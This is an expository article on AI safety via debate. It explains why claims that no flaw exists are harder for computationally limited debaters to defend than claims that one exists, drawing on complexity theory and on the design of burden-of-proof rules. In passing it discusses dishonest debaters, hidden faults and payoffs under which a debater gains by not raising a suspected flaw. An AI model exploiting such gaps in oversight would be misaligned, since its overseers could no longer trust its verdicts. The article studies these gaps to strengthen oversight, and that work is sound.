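# Existential and universal claims in debate between computationally bounded AI systems

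## Witnesses, claims of absence and debate between limited AI systems

AI safety via debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems whose work is too hard for people to check directly. Two AI debaters argue for opposite answers to a question, and a weaker judge, typically a person, picks the winner. A small code review example shows that some answers are much easier to defend in a debate than others.

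A programmer writes a function that divides one whole number by another. Both numbers lie between −2,147,483,648 and 2,147,483,647, the range that fits into 32 bits, and the function already handles division by zero. Debater A says the function crashes on no input. Debater B says it crashes on some input and gives −2,147,483,648 divided by −1 as an example. The result should be 2,147,483,648, which is one more than the largest number the format can hold, and in many programming environments the program halts with an error. The judge runs the function on this one input, sees it crash, and declares B the winner.

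Suppose the programmer now repairs that case. A again says that the function crashes on no input, and this time A is right, but no single input can prove it. Each normal run rules out a crash for only one of about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of numbers, and at a billion runs per second the judge would need about 585 years to try them all. Meanwhile, B can keep claiming that some input causes a crash.

### What debate is for

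*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. The project is a larger output than a division function, which can be checked without two AI systems. It involves many decisions with several defensible choices, and some requirements that the task doesn't state. For example, the agent should not compute hundreds of subgroup statistics and then build the paper around the most surprising one. A person who reads the finished paper may have no way of noticing that this happened. A second AI system might notice if it can go through the data and code and is rewarded for finding faults.

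*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses the example of drafting laws and contracts, where misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. To be sure that a long contract has no errors, an expert would have to read every passage, which would take far too much of the expert's time if the contract is one training example among many. As with the paper and the function, the question is whether there is anything wrong anywhere in the contract.

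Debate is primarily a training method. The judge's verdict decides which debater gets the reward, and over many games the models should learn that true answers win. Beth Barnes, who had studied debate with people standing in for the models, warned in an interview with Daniel Filan against reading too much into one transcript, because a win is evidence for the winning answer only if the opponent played reasonably and raised the criticisms that mattered. This condition still matters after training. In the scheme of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, no person judges the debates at that stage, and the user trusts A's output as long as B points out no flaw, so the user relies heavily on B to raise any flaw that matters.

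In this literature, the "honest" debater is the one arguing for the correct answer, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a companion post to the 2023 paper, puts it, and the dishonest debater is the one arguing for the false answer. The words describe a debater's role in one debate, not its character, so B was the honest debater before the repair and A was the honest debater after it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) separates honesty about the claim under assessment from the safety of the whole interaction, since a debater can establish a true claim and still steer how the judge reads the evidence.

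### Why the limits of the debaters matter

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), the original proposal, assumed in its theoretical analysis that debaters have unlimited computation. Such a debater could try every input to the division function and would find a crash if one existed, so its failure to show one would settle the matter in A's favor.

A bounded debater can run only a feasible number of computation steps. Theorists usually model "feasible" as polynomial in the size of the question, n, so the number of steps may grow like n² or n³ but not like 2ⁿ. For n = 100, n² is 10,000, while 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰, which would take some 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second. The convention is rough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* notes that the convention counts a running time of n¹⁰⁰⁰ as feasible, although that is far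 too slow to be practical, and that some problems with very long worst-case running times are quick to solve on most of the instances people care about.

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, think even a superhuman AI system is unlikely to escape these limits. Such a system is still a computer, so if a Turing machine, perhaps a quantum one, can efficiently simulate any computer that physics allows, the system should not be able to solve the worst cases of the hard search problems described below. Where an AI system seems to solve such a problem, as AlphaFold does with protein folding, they suspect that it has learned something about the particular instances that nature produces. A bounded debater may therefore be very good at finding bugs in ordinary code and still have no reliable way of finding a bug that somebody has hidden well.

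Lechner and colleagues also point out that a winning strategy can exist without anyone being able to find it. This causes most of the difficulty with claims of absence, because when a bounded B shows no crashing input, either there is none or B has missed it, and the judge sees the same thing in both cases.

### Existential and universal claims

To state the code-review case generally, let x be the program, w an input, and R(x, w) the statement "program x crashes on input w within an agreed number of steps". A witness is a w for which R(x, w) holds. To be useful to a judge, a witness must be short and R must be easy to check. In the example, the witness is a pair of numbers, and the check is one run of the program.

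B's claim is existential, which means that it asserts at least one witness:

∃w R(x, w)

A's claim is universal. It asserts that every case passes, or in other words that there is no counterexample:

∀w not R(x, w)

Each formula is the negation of the other. Denying that some input crashes the program means claiming that every input is safe, and vice versa. Exactly one of the two claims is true, so in any debate over a question of this form, one debater argues for the existential claim and the other argues for the universal one.

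"Does this function crash on some input?" and "is this function free of crashes?" are the same question with "yes" and "no" exchanged. Under either wording, a single crashing input would prove B right, while A, who argues that the function never crashes, has nothing comparable to show. Because this asymmetry is between the two sides, we can't tell how well debate will handle a question by whether it is worded as existential or universal.

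A's position is difficult when the number of cases grows exponentially with the size of the question, as the number of possible inputs does with their length, and not simply because its claim is universal. Anyone can test the universal claim that none of the five keys on a ring opens a door by trying all five. The claim that no ten-digit code opens a safe has the same logical form but ten billion cases. In a debate about a written argument of forty steps, a bounded debater can check the universal claim that every step is correct, provided that it can judge each step.

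Northeastern University's *Debates and Proofs*, a set of goals for a course that teaches algorithms through debates, explains when a win amounts to a proof. A defender's win proves a claim true if the claim contains only "there exists" and "or", and an attacker's win proves a claim false if it contains only "for all" and "and". But when the defender of a "for all" claim wins, the debate gives no reason why the claim holds. B's win in the debate over the original function therefore proved that the claim about it was false. If A wins the debate over the repaired function merely because B has no counterexample, the judge learns only that B failed to find one.

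### NP, coNP and MA

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, has names for these situations. The names are defined using certificates, which are short objects that let a checker confirm an answer quickly. A witness is the certificate for an existential claim.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have certificates checkable in polynomial time. An everyday example is whether a hundred wedding guests can be seated at ten tables so that no two people who have quarrelled share a table. Finding a seating plan may take a long time, but it is easy to check one against the list of quarrels. The standard computational example is satisfiability, which asks whether a logical formula is true for some assignment of "true" and "false" to its variables. For the formula "(p or q) and (not p or not q)", the assignment of p true and q false is a certificate.

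coNP is the mirror image, the class of questions whose "no" answers have such certificates. Does every possible seating plan put two enemies together? One good plan proves that the answer is no. The computational counterpart is validity, which asks whether a formula comes out true under every choice of values. One choice that makes it false settles the matter for "no". For "yes", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, one has to show that the formula holds under all 2ⁿ choices for n variables, and with fifty variables that is already about 10¹⁵.

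MA, short for "Merlin–Arthur", is the class of questions whose "yes" answers have a short certificate that a checker can confirm with high probability by making random choices. In the usual definition, the checker accepts a good certificate more than two times in three, and when the answer is "no" it accepts any certificate less than one time in three. Suppose a town wants to know whether there is a slogan that at least 60 per cent of residents would like, and every slogan that falls short would please fewer than 40 per cent. The certificate is the slogan, and a poll of a hundred randomly chosen residents will give the right verdict on it more than nine times in ten.

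A computational example is whether a long algebraic expression equals some expression half its length. The certificate is the shorter expression, and the checker substitutes random numbers for the variables in both and compares the results. If the two are different polynomials of degree 100, and each variable is chosen at random from a million values, the probability that they agree is at most 1 in 10,000.

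### Oracles, completeness and soundness

The relation R in the code example is a program anyone can run, but checking a contract or a research paper takes human judgement, which nobody can write down as code. Theorists therefore represent that judgement as an oracle, a source of answers that an algorithm can query without seeing how the answers are produced. A remote service that takes a query and returns 0 or 1 is an oracle in this sense if the caller cannot inspect its code.

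Brown-Cohen and colleagues let both the debaters and the judge query the oracle. When a debater queries it, the debater predicts what a person would say if asked, for example, whether a certain study has a clear methodological flaw. When the judge queries it, an actual person answers, and only these queries count towards the human time used. People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so the oracle may also be random. This is one reason MA appears in this literature alongside NP. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the questions in these two classes, with human judgement as the oracle, arguably the most important for safety, because they fit the case in which an AI system proposes a plan and argues step by step that it will work.

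The rules of a debate should achieve completeness, which means that true answers can win, and soundness, which means that false answers cannot. Ticket inspection on a train is complete if every passenger with a valid ticket gets through, and sound if nobody without one does. Either property can hold without the other. For example, an inspection that lets everybody through is complete but not sound.

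One computational example is a checker for the claim that a number is composite, meaning a product of smaller numbers. It accepts a pair of whole numbers greater than 1 if their product is the number in question. *Proof Complexity Notes* gives the example of 1,906,001, where the proof is 1009 × 1889 and checking it takes one multiplication. The checker is complete because every composite number has such a pair, and sound because no prime number has one.

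In a debate, completeness and soundness must both hold against an opponent who is trying to win. The definition in Brown-Cohen and colleagues uses two numbers, c above one half and s below it. Whatever the opponent does, the honest debater must get the judge to say "yes" with probability at least c when the true answer is "yes", and the judge must say "yes" with probability at most s when the true answer is "no". The honest debater must also do this within a fixed number of steps, while the opponent may compute without limit. The composite-number checker would not meet this definition as it stands, because its completeness guarantees only that a pair of factors exists, not that a bounded debater can produce it.

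### Finding a witness and certifying that there is none

B has to find a witness among an enormous number of candidates. A has a different problem, because even if A somehow knew for certain that no witness exists, A would still need something short to show the judge.

Each difficulty corresponds to its own open problem. The first is whether P, the class of questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, equals NP, which would mean that a quickly checkable witness can always be found quickly. The second is whether NP equals coNP, which would mean that certificates of absence can always be short. Most complexity theorists expect both answers to be no, but nobody has proved either. A proof that P equals NP would remove both difficulties, because the run of a fast algorithm certifies whichever answer it gives. A proof that NP equals coNP would show only that short certificates of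 absence exist, and debaters with limited computation might still be unable to find them.

Factoring shows that a claim can have a short certificate that is hard to find. The number 1,906,001 has no divisor between 2 and 1000, and proving this doesn't require trying all 999 candidates. The number equals 1009 × 1889, both factors are prime, and prime factorisation is unique, so it has no divisor between 1 and 1009. This factorisation is a one-line certificate for a universal claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses factoring as its example of a problem with short certificates for both answers but no known polynomial-time algorithm on a conventional computer. For a number of several hundred digits, either debater could convince the judge if it had the factors, but both may be unable to find them. A debater can even know that a witness exists and be unable to produce it, a problem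 that also arises in what researchers call obfuscated arguments.

A formula is satisfiable if some choice of values makes it true, and that choice is a short proof of satisfiability. For a formula that no choice makes true, Beame lists several candidates for a proof in *An Introduction to Proof Complexity*, including the transcript of a failed search for a satisfying choice. He leaves open whether any kind of proof can always be short.

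A can support its claim about the repaired division function with a short argument. Dividing a number by a nonzero integer never increases its absolute value, so the quotient can leave the 32-bit range only when −2,147,483,648 is divided by −1, and the repair handles that case. A judge who can follow this argument needs no test runs. A could give it because the function does one thing and its arithmetic is simple. For a program with a million lines, A may be just as right but have no argument that a judge could read.

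## Why showing absence costs more than showing presence

When a judge can run a program but not read it, confirming that no input crashes it takes far more runs than confirming that some input does. The proof is short and relies on no unproved assumption.

### Searching a black box

A box has N numbered cells, at most one of which holds a witness. Each query checks one cell and returns "witness" or "empty", and queries are the only way to learn what is inside. In the code-review example, each cell is an input and each query is a test run.

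If B says that cell 731 holds the witness, the judge queries cell 731 and the debate is over, whether N is a thousand or a trillion.

Now suppose the box is empty, and A says so and gives the judge a certificate, which can be any length and can take unlimited computation to write. The judge reads it, queries some cells, finds them empty and accepts the claim. Suppose the judge left at least one cell unread, say cell 52. If a second box differed from the first only in having a witness in cell 52, A could give the judge the same certificate, and the judge would make the same queries, get the same answers and wrongly accept. The same argument applies to any unread cell, so a judge who must never be fooled has to read all N cells before accepting, and the certificate saves no queries.

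Random choices don't help the judge much. By the MA standard, the judge's probability of accepting must drop from above 2/3 for an empty box to below 1/3 for a box with a witness. If the judge reads at most T cells, some cell has at most a T/N chance of being read. A witness in that cell affects the judge's decision only if the judge reads the cell, so it lowers the probability of acceptance by at most T/N. The drop must be more than 1/3, so T must be more than N/3. Questioning A doesn't help either, because a dishonest A can give whatever answers it would have given about an empty box.

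B can save the judge this work by finding the witness, but B has to search too. If the witness is equally likely to be in any cell, T different queries find it with probability T/N. No search order improves on this, because each failed query leaves the remaining cells equally likely. With N = 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion cells, and T = 10⁹ queries, B's chance of finding the witness is about one in 1,100. For an even chance, B would need about 550 billion queries. With N = 2⁶⁰, a billion queries would succeed about once in 1.15 billion attempts.

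B's silence is therefore very weak evidence that the box holds no witness. A judge who initially thought a witness 50 per cent likely should lower that estimate only to 49.98 per cent after learning that B made a billion queries without finding one.

### Oracles and human judgement

Baker, Gill and Solovay (1975), in *Relativizations of the P =? NP Question*, used the same idea to separate NP from coNP in the presence of an oracle. Their oracle is a set of strings of 0s and 1s, and each query tests whether a given string belongs to the set. They ask whether the set contains any string of length n. There are 2ⁿ candidates, so n = 40 gives the box just described. A "yes" answer has an easy certificate, the string itself. They construct a set for which "no" answers have no certificates that a polynomial-time checker can rely on.

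They do this by going through every polynomial-time checker in turn. For each checker, they choose a length n at which it doesn't have time to query all 2ⁿ strings. For example, a checker limited to n⁵ steps can make at most about 102 million queries at n = 40, but there are 1.1 trillion strings of that length. At this point the set contains no string of length n, and they look at what the checker does with the claim that it contains none.

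- If no certificate makes the checker accept, they leave the set without any string of that length. The claim is true and the checker cannot confirm it.
- If some certificate makes the checker accept, they add a string of length n that the checker did not query in that run. The run goes exactly as before, but now the checker has accepted a false claim.

Either way the checker fails. By spacing the lengths far enough apart, Baker and colleagues make sure that later additions don't affect earlier runs.

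This matters for debate because Brown-Cohen and colleagues model human judgement as an oracle. Suppose A claims that no three clauses of a 1,000-clause contract combine to create a loophole. There are 166,167,000 sets of three clauses, and only a lawyer can judge whether a given set creates one. At one minute per set, the lawyer would need almost 1,400 working years. If the verdict on one set gave no information about any other, the box argument would apply in full, and the lawyer would have to check every set, whatever certificate A supplied.

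For ordinary programs, there is a way around this in theory. A single prover with unlimited computation can convince a polynomial-time checker that no witness exists by answering a series of random questions. This follows from the theorem IP = PSPACE, which covers every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the theorem is false when the computation includes calls to a black box, such as a lawyer's judgement. The theorem's proof turns the computation into an algebraic formula and tests the formula at random points, and nobody can write a lawyer's judgement as a formula. This is why they make two provers compete instead of relying on one.

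How far the box argument applies to people depends on how much structure their judgements have. Baker and colleagues also construct an oracle with which P equals NP, and another with which P and NP differ but NP equals coNP, so a black box does not always make absence harder to show than presence. But Bennett and Gill (1981) proved, in *Relative to a random oracle A*, that with a random oracle, a set whose members are chosen by coin tosses, P, NP and coNP all differ with probability 1. A lawyer's judgement is surely not random like this. A lawyer who reads that one clause overrides all the others may be able to dismiss millions of combinations at once. However, A has to find such a shortcut and persuade the judge that it is valid, and the bare oracle model provides for neither step.

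### When the judge can read the program

Suppose a function takes a whole number x of up to 40 binary digits and crashes if x² + 1 is divisible by 4. Testing every input would take 1.1 trillion runs, but reading the code is much quicker. The square of an even number is divisible by 4, and the square of an odd number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, so x² + 1 always leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 and the function never crashes. The box argument doesn't work here, because nobody can plant a crashing input without changing code that the judge has read.

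NP is conjectured to differ from coNP, which would mean that some true claims of absence about readable programs have no short proof. The conjecture remains unproved, and the oracle results explain part of the difficulty. Planting a witness in an unread place does not use the program's contents, and an argument that works equally well with every oracle cannot show that NP and coNP differ, because they are equal with some oracles.

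In *The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems*, Cook and Reckhow (1979) restated the conjecture as a question about the length of proofs in logic. A fast procedure can translate the program and step limit into a logical formula that is satisfiable exactly when some input crashes the program within that limit. A's claim is then that the formula is unsatisfiable, or equivalently that its negation is a tautology, meaning it is true whatever values its variables take.

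Cook and Reckhow define a proof system as any polynomial-time procedure for checking proofs under which every tautology has at least one proof and no other formula has any. The system is polynomially bounded if every tautology has a proof whose length is at most some fixed polynomial in the length of the tautology. If that polynomial were n³, a tautology of 1,000 symbols would have a proof of at most a billion symbols. They prove that NP equals coNP if and only if some proof system is polynomially bounded.

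In one direction, if some proof system has a short proof of every tautology, then A's claim of absence translates into a tautology with a short proof that the judge can check. In the other direction, if NP equals coNP, then every tautology has a short certificate that some fast checker accepts. That checker is a proof system under the broad definition, even if it looks nothing like ordinary logic.

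The breadth of the definition also makes the conjecture hard to prove. Showing that NP differs from coNP requires ruling out every possible proof system, including those nobody has invented. Cook and Reckhow conjectured that no conventional system is polynomially bounded, but could show this only for some restricted ones.

The pigeonhole principle says that eleven letters cannot go into ten pigeonholes with at most one letter in each. A person can see this by counting. The principle can also be written as a logical formula, with a variable for each pairing of a letter and a hole. Krajíček (2019), in *The Cook-Reckhow definition*, calls this formula the prime example of a tautology that is hard to prove in weaker systems. Cook and Reckhow show that in a stronger system, where a proof may abbreviate long formulas and build further abbreviations from those, the proof no longer has to grow exponentially.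 So A may have no short argument for a true claim because of the kind of argument the rules allow.

The conjecture also concerns worst cases. If it is true, every proof system has tautologies without short proofs, but the formula for a particular piece of software could still have a short proof.

### If P equals NP, or only NP equals coNP

If P equals NP, a polynomial-time algorithm can determine whether a program has a crashing input, and B can use it to find one. B first asks whether any crashing input exists. If the answer is yes, B asks whether one begins with 0. If so, B keeps the 0, and otherwise the first digit must be 1. B settles the remaining digits in the same way and has a complete 40-digit input after at most 41 questions. Baker and colleagues use this kind of step-by-step construction in one of their proofs. If the answer to the first question is no, the algorithm's run serves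 as A's certificate.

Cook and Reckhow note that if P equaled NP, the consequences would reach well beyond software. Given any statement of set theory and any number n, an algorithm could determine in polynomially many steps whether the statement has a proof of length n or less.

If NP equals coNP but P does not equal NP, A may still be unable to find the short certificates. The second oracle of Baker and colleagues is an example. They encode each claim of absence as a string u and build the oracle so that the claim is true exactly when its set contains a string that begins with u and is twice as long. The second half of that string is the certificate, and anyone who has it can confirm the claim with one query. But if u has 100 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible second halves, and no polynomial-time method finds the right one in every case, since such a method would make P equal NP for this oracle.

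If NP equaled coNP, longer exchanges would also be simpler. For example, the claim "there is a plan such that, for every objection, there is a good reply" alternates between "there is" and "for every". Baker and colleagues cite a result of Albert Meyer and Larry Stockmeyer which implies that all claims with a fixed number of such alternations would then have short certificates too. One document could replace the whole exchange, if someone could find it.

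### The Pythagorean triples problem

Mathematicians have proved both presence and absence in one large search of this kind. A Pythagorean triple consists of three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, studied whether the numbers from 1 to n can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. They proved that such a colouring exists for n up to 7,824 and that none exists from 7,825 onwards.

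The witness for 7,824 is a list of colours. It takes up 978 bytes at one binary digit per number, which is less than a page of text, and a computer can check it in a second. The claim for 7,825 is that all 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings fail, and the number of colourings is 2,356 digits long.

Heule and colleagues translated the problem into a logical formula rather than trying the colourings one by one. They split it into a million cases, each of which fixes the colours of between 12 and 49 numbers. For each case, a program showed that no choice of colours for the remaining numbers works, and it recorded every step so that a separate program could check the proof. They also had to prove that the million cases cover every possibility, because a single missing case could have contained a valid colouring.

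| | 1 to 7,824 | 1 to 7,825 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | a valid colouring exists | no valid colouring exists |
| What the checker receives | 978 bytes | a proof of almost 200 terabytes |
| Time to check | about a second | about 16,000 processor hours |

The proof is about 200 billion times as long as the witness. It is too large to share, so Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte certificate from which anyone can rebuild the proof. Rebuilding it takes about another 13,000 processor hours, bringing the total to more than three years on a single processor.

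The explanation of why 7,825 fails is very short. In every valid colouring of the numbers up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 share one colour, while 625 and 7,800 share the other. Both pairs form a triple with 7,825, since 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² both equal 7,825², so 7,825 can take neither colour. A judge can check this arithmetic by hand, but has no quick way to check the universal claim that the pairs are coloured this way in every valid colouring.

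The example does not prove that showing absence has to take this much work. Heule and colleagues leave open whether a human-readable proof exists, and one could still be found. The witness for 7,824 was also hard to find. They split that problem into a million cases, and only one contained any valid colourings. The witness saves the checker work, but only after somebody has done the searching.

### Universal claims over few cases

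Checking the colouring for 7,824 also means checking a universal claim, that every triple contains both colours, but this takes only a second because there are only 9,465 triples. The claim about 7,825 takes far more computation to check because it covers 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings and nobody knows a short way to rule them all out.

The box argument also causes no practical difficulty when N is only 5,000. The judge must still read every cell, but at a thousand test runs per second this takes five seconds. If each query takes a lawyer two minutes, 5,000 queries take about 167 hours, or roughly a month of full-time work, which may still be acceptable for one important contract.

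A universal claim can be easy to check even when it covers a very large number of cases. Some universal claims have short certificates, as the claim about x² + 1 does. Others, if false, would have so many counterexamples that a random sample would almost certainly find one. If one cell in a hundred were a counterexample, a thousand random queries would miss them all only about once in 23,000 attempts, however many cells the box had.

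## Which side an honest debater can defend

An honest debater who holds a witness, or a certificate that no witness exists, can show it to the judge and win. Often neither debater has anything to show, and the judge must still name a winner. The burden of proof is the rule that determines who loses in that situation.

### Two places to put the burden of proof

In the code review, B says that some input crashes the program and A says that none does. Under the rule "show a witness or lose", B wins by presenting an input that the judge sees crash the program, and otherwise A wins. Under the rule "prove absence or lose", A wins by presenting a certificate that passes the judge's check, and otherwise B wins. The table is for a judge who checks correctly, so false witnesses and false certificates never pass.

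| Situation | Honest debater | "Show a witness or lose" | "Prove absence or lose" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A witness exists and the honest debater has it | B | B wins | B wins |
| A witness exists but the honest debater lacks it | B | A wins (wrong) | B wins |
| No witness exists and the honest debater has a certificate of that | A | A wins | A wins |
| No witness exists and the honest debater has no certificate | A | A wins | B wins (wrong) |

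If B must show a crashing input or lose, the judge will never condemn a sound program but will sometimes clear a faulty one because B missed the input that crashes it. Requiring A to prove that no crashing input exists ensures that the judge never clears a faulty program, but the judge will then sometimes condemn a sound program because A could not prove it sound.

How much a verdict establishes depends on the rule and on who wins. Under "show a witness or lose", the judge has seen the program crash if B wins, but if A wins, the judge knows only that these debaters found no crashing input. Under "prove absence or lose", A wins by giving a proof that no input crashes the program, while a win for B means only that these debaters found no such proof.

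Randomizing the verdict doesn't help. Suppose that when neither debater shows anything, the judge declares A the winner with probability q. If a witness exists but B lacks it, B is the honest debater and wins with probability 1 − q. If no witness exists and A lacks a certificate, A is the honest debater and wins with probability q. These probabilities can't both be above one half. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras's definition of a working debate requires the honest debater to win more than half the time whichever answer is true, so no value of q satisfies it unless something else in the debate helps the judge distinguish the two cases.

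The rule also affects what debaters learn to say. In the original proposal by Irving and colleagues, the debaters choose which answers to argue for. Under "show a witness or lose", a debater does best to claim a crash when it has a crashing input and to claim that none exists otherwise. After training, the system would call a program safe whenever it couldn't find a crashing input. Under "prove absence or lose", it would call a program safe only when it had a proof, and would call all the others faulty, including many that never crash.

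Northeastern University's goals for its debate course include the expectation that practice will fix some of this, because a student who argues for the correct side can always improve after a loss and should eventually discover the winning strategy. For B, that strategy is to name the crashing input. But in a black box with 2⁶⁰ cells, B could lose every game in a realistic training run and learn almost nothing, since each failed query rules out only one cell. A's position may be worse, because A has no winning strategy to discover under "prove absence or lose" if no short certificate exists.

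### The chance of an undetected witness

When A wins because B showed nothing, the judge can still estimate how likely it is that a witness exists. Let p be the probability, before the debate, that the program has a crashing input. Let f be B's detection rate, the probability that B finds a witness when one exists. B shows nothing if a witness exists and B misses it, which has probability p(1 − f), or if there is no witness, which has probability 1 − p. After B has shown nothing, the probability that a witness exists is therefore

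p(1 − f) / (p(1 − f) + 1 − p) = p(1 − f) / (1 − pf)

Suppose 500 of 1,000 programs have a crashing input, so p = 0.5. If f = 0.9, B exposes 450 of the faulty programs and misses 50. The judge clears those 50 along with the 500 sound programs, so 9 per cent of the cleared programs (50 of 550) are faulty. If f = 0.1, B exposes only 50 and misses 450, so 47 per cent of the cleared programs (450 of 950) are faulty. That is close to the 50 per cent rate among all the programs, so the judge has learned very little from the debate.

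The table gives the probability that a witness exists after B has shown none.

| Probability before the debate | f = 10% | f = 50% | f = 90% | f = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 47% | 33% | 9% | 1% |
| 90% | 89% | 82% | 47% | 8% |

The judge can end with a low probability that a program is faulty even if B searched badly. If 1 per cent of programs are faulty and B catches only one in ten of those, a search that finds nothing lowers the probability from 1 per cent to just 0.9 per cent. If 90 per cent are faulty and B catches nine in ten of those, a search that finds nothing still leaves the judge close to even odds.

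The calculation also needs the right f. B may find 90 per cent of ordinary faults but only 10 per cent of deliberately hidden ones, so finding nothing is much weaker evidence against hidden faults than against ordinary ones. The judge may not know which kind to worry about. The debate itself doesn't reveal f, so someone has to measure it separately, for example on programs with known faults.

The number of cases is a poor guide to f. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* contrasts two problems about routes on a map that visit no junction twice. On a map with twenty junctions, there can be about 17 quadrillion such routes between two towns. Suppose A claims that every route between the towns is longer than 20 kilometres. B can refute this with a route of at most 20 kilometres. A standard algorithm finds the shortest route quickly, so f = 1, and if B shows no such route, none exists.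 Now suppose A claims that every route is at most 20 kilometres long. This claim covers the same routes, but B needs one longer than 20 kilometres. Finding one is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method would also solve every problem in NP quickly.

The judge can also use these probabilities to decide which side should bear the burden of proof. With p = 0.5 and f = 0.9, the rule "show a witness or lose" clears 50 faulty programs out of every 1,000 programs judged. Suppose A can certify only one sound program in a hundred. Then "prove absence or lose" clears no faulty programs but condemns 495 of the 500 sound ones. This second rule is better only if clearing a faulty program is at least about ten times as bad as condemning a sound one. That could easily be true for pacemaker software but probably isn't for a photo editor.

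### Leaving the question open

The judge could also refuse to pick a winner. One commenter on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay about why debate might correct a judge's mistakes, suggests letting the judge answer "I don't know", in which case the debaters would either split the reward or get none.

This replaces wrong verdicts with open ones, but somebody still has to decide whether to run the program. The formula needs a small change because A's failure to prove absence can also be evidence of a fault. Suppose A can normally certify half of all sound programs, with p = 0.5 and f = 0.9 as before. Out of 1,000 programs, 50 faulty ones and 250 sound ones end with an open verdict. The chance of a fault given an open verdict is therefore 17 per cent, rather than the 9 per cent that B's silence alone would suggest. For large programs that A can almost never certify, the chance is again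 about 9 per cent.

If open verdicts are available, debaters may use them to avoid difficult questions. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater for admitting ignorance only if it can defend that admission. In their example, a debate about a long board game can show only 100 moves. One debater says the game will take too long to settle, and the two then play it out. If the opponent wins within 100 moves, the question could have been settled. In the code review, either debater could defeat a plea of ignorance with a crashing input or a proof of absence. Irving and colleagues expect people to notice if debaters plead ignorance constantly, but worry that people might not notice when a debater should have pleaded ignorance and didn't, if its opponent couldn't win by pointing this out.

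Payoffs also affect whether B raises a suspicion at all. To encourage debaters to concede when they are beaten, *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes giving a debater one point for a convincing refutation and deducting two for being convincingly refuted. But suppose B has found a flaw that is 40 per cent likely to be real, and the judge will believe B until A answers. If B raises it, B gains one point and then loses two with probability 0.6, for an expected loss of 0.2 points, so B does better by staying quiet. If the only payoff is for winning or losing the whole debate, B loses by staying quiet and so has an incentive to raise the flaw. For claims of absence, a scoring rule that rewards concessions could therefore lower the detection rate.

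### Doubly-efficient debate with a witness

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that debate can work between bounded debaters if the honest debater who claims that a witness exists already has one. They call their approach doubly-efficient debate, because the honest debater needs only polynomially many steps and the judge needs far fewer. In their protocol, A claims that a witness exists, so A has the role that B had in the code review.

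Suppose the question is whether any of six invoices, for 12, 19, 27, 33, 41 and 58 dollars, add up to exactly 100 dollars. A says some do.

1. A presents a witness, which is a set of invoices that supposedly adds up to 100.
2. A writes out a transcript of the check, in this case the running total after each invoice.
3. B names one step that it says is wrong, along with the earlier entries on which that step depends.
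4. The judge reads only those entries and checks the step. If the step requires human judgement, the judge puts one question to a person. A wins if the step is right, and B wins if it is wrong.

No set of these invoices adds up to 100. A presents 41, 27, 19 and 12, which add up to 99, but gives the running totals as 41, 68, 88 and 100. B adds up the same numbers and points out that the third total is wrong. The judge sees that 68 plus 19 is 87, not 88, and B wins.

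B has to name the first wrong entry. The final total of 100 is also wrong, but it follows from the previous entry, since 88 plus 12 is 100. If B had named that step, the judge would have found nothing wrong with it and A would have won. Irving and colleagues use a similar rule in their example of a proof thousands of pages long. A debater who attacks the proof must say where the first mistake is, and can't keep blaming one earlier lemma after another.

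If A's witness is false, B can always find a step in A's transcript that doesn't follow from the steps before it. A correct run of the check would end in "no", while A's transcript ends in "yes", so the two must differ somewhere. At the first difference, A's earlier entries are all correct, but the new entry doesn't follow from them. B can find that entry by running the check once. If A's witness is genuine and the transcript is accurate, every step passes and B can't win by naming any of them.

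"Every step of this check is right" is a universal claim, but it has only as many cases as the check has steps, so B can go through them all.

B also has to refute only the witness that A offers. In the invoice example, B doesn't have to show that all 63 possible sets fail to add up to 100. With sixty invoices there would be more than 10¹⁸ sets, but B would still need at most 59 additions to check the one A offered. The protocol's rule is "show a witness or lose", so B wins if A's witness is false.

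The honest A is given a witness, which the honest B doesn't need. Theorem 7.1 of Brown-Cohen and colleagues covers every question in NP, with human judgement as an oracle. If checking the witness takes T steps, the honest debater always wins using roughly T steps, and the judge needs a constant number of queries however large T is. But the theorem holds "given a witness", so A's step count excludes the search for one. Suppose the invoices had to add up to 101 instead. The set 27, 33 and 41 would do, but A might miss it and present 12, 33 and 58, which add up to 103. B would then win although the true answer was yes. This wouldn't contradict the theorem, because A never had the witness.

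An honest debater can use this protocol to defend a claim of absence only by turning its argument into a witness. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a researcher asks whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The witness is a research plan with a justification for each step, and checking it means going through the justifications and carrying out the plan. For the claim that a program never crashes, A would have to find a proof to serve as the witness.

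Some steps of the caffeine check depend on opinion, such as whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. For these, A states the probability that a person would say yes, for example three quarters. If B objects, the judge asks a number of people, and A wins if the share who say yes is close enough to A's figure. In the simplified description in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, A wins if B never objects, so B again has to find the faulty step.

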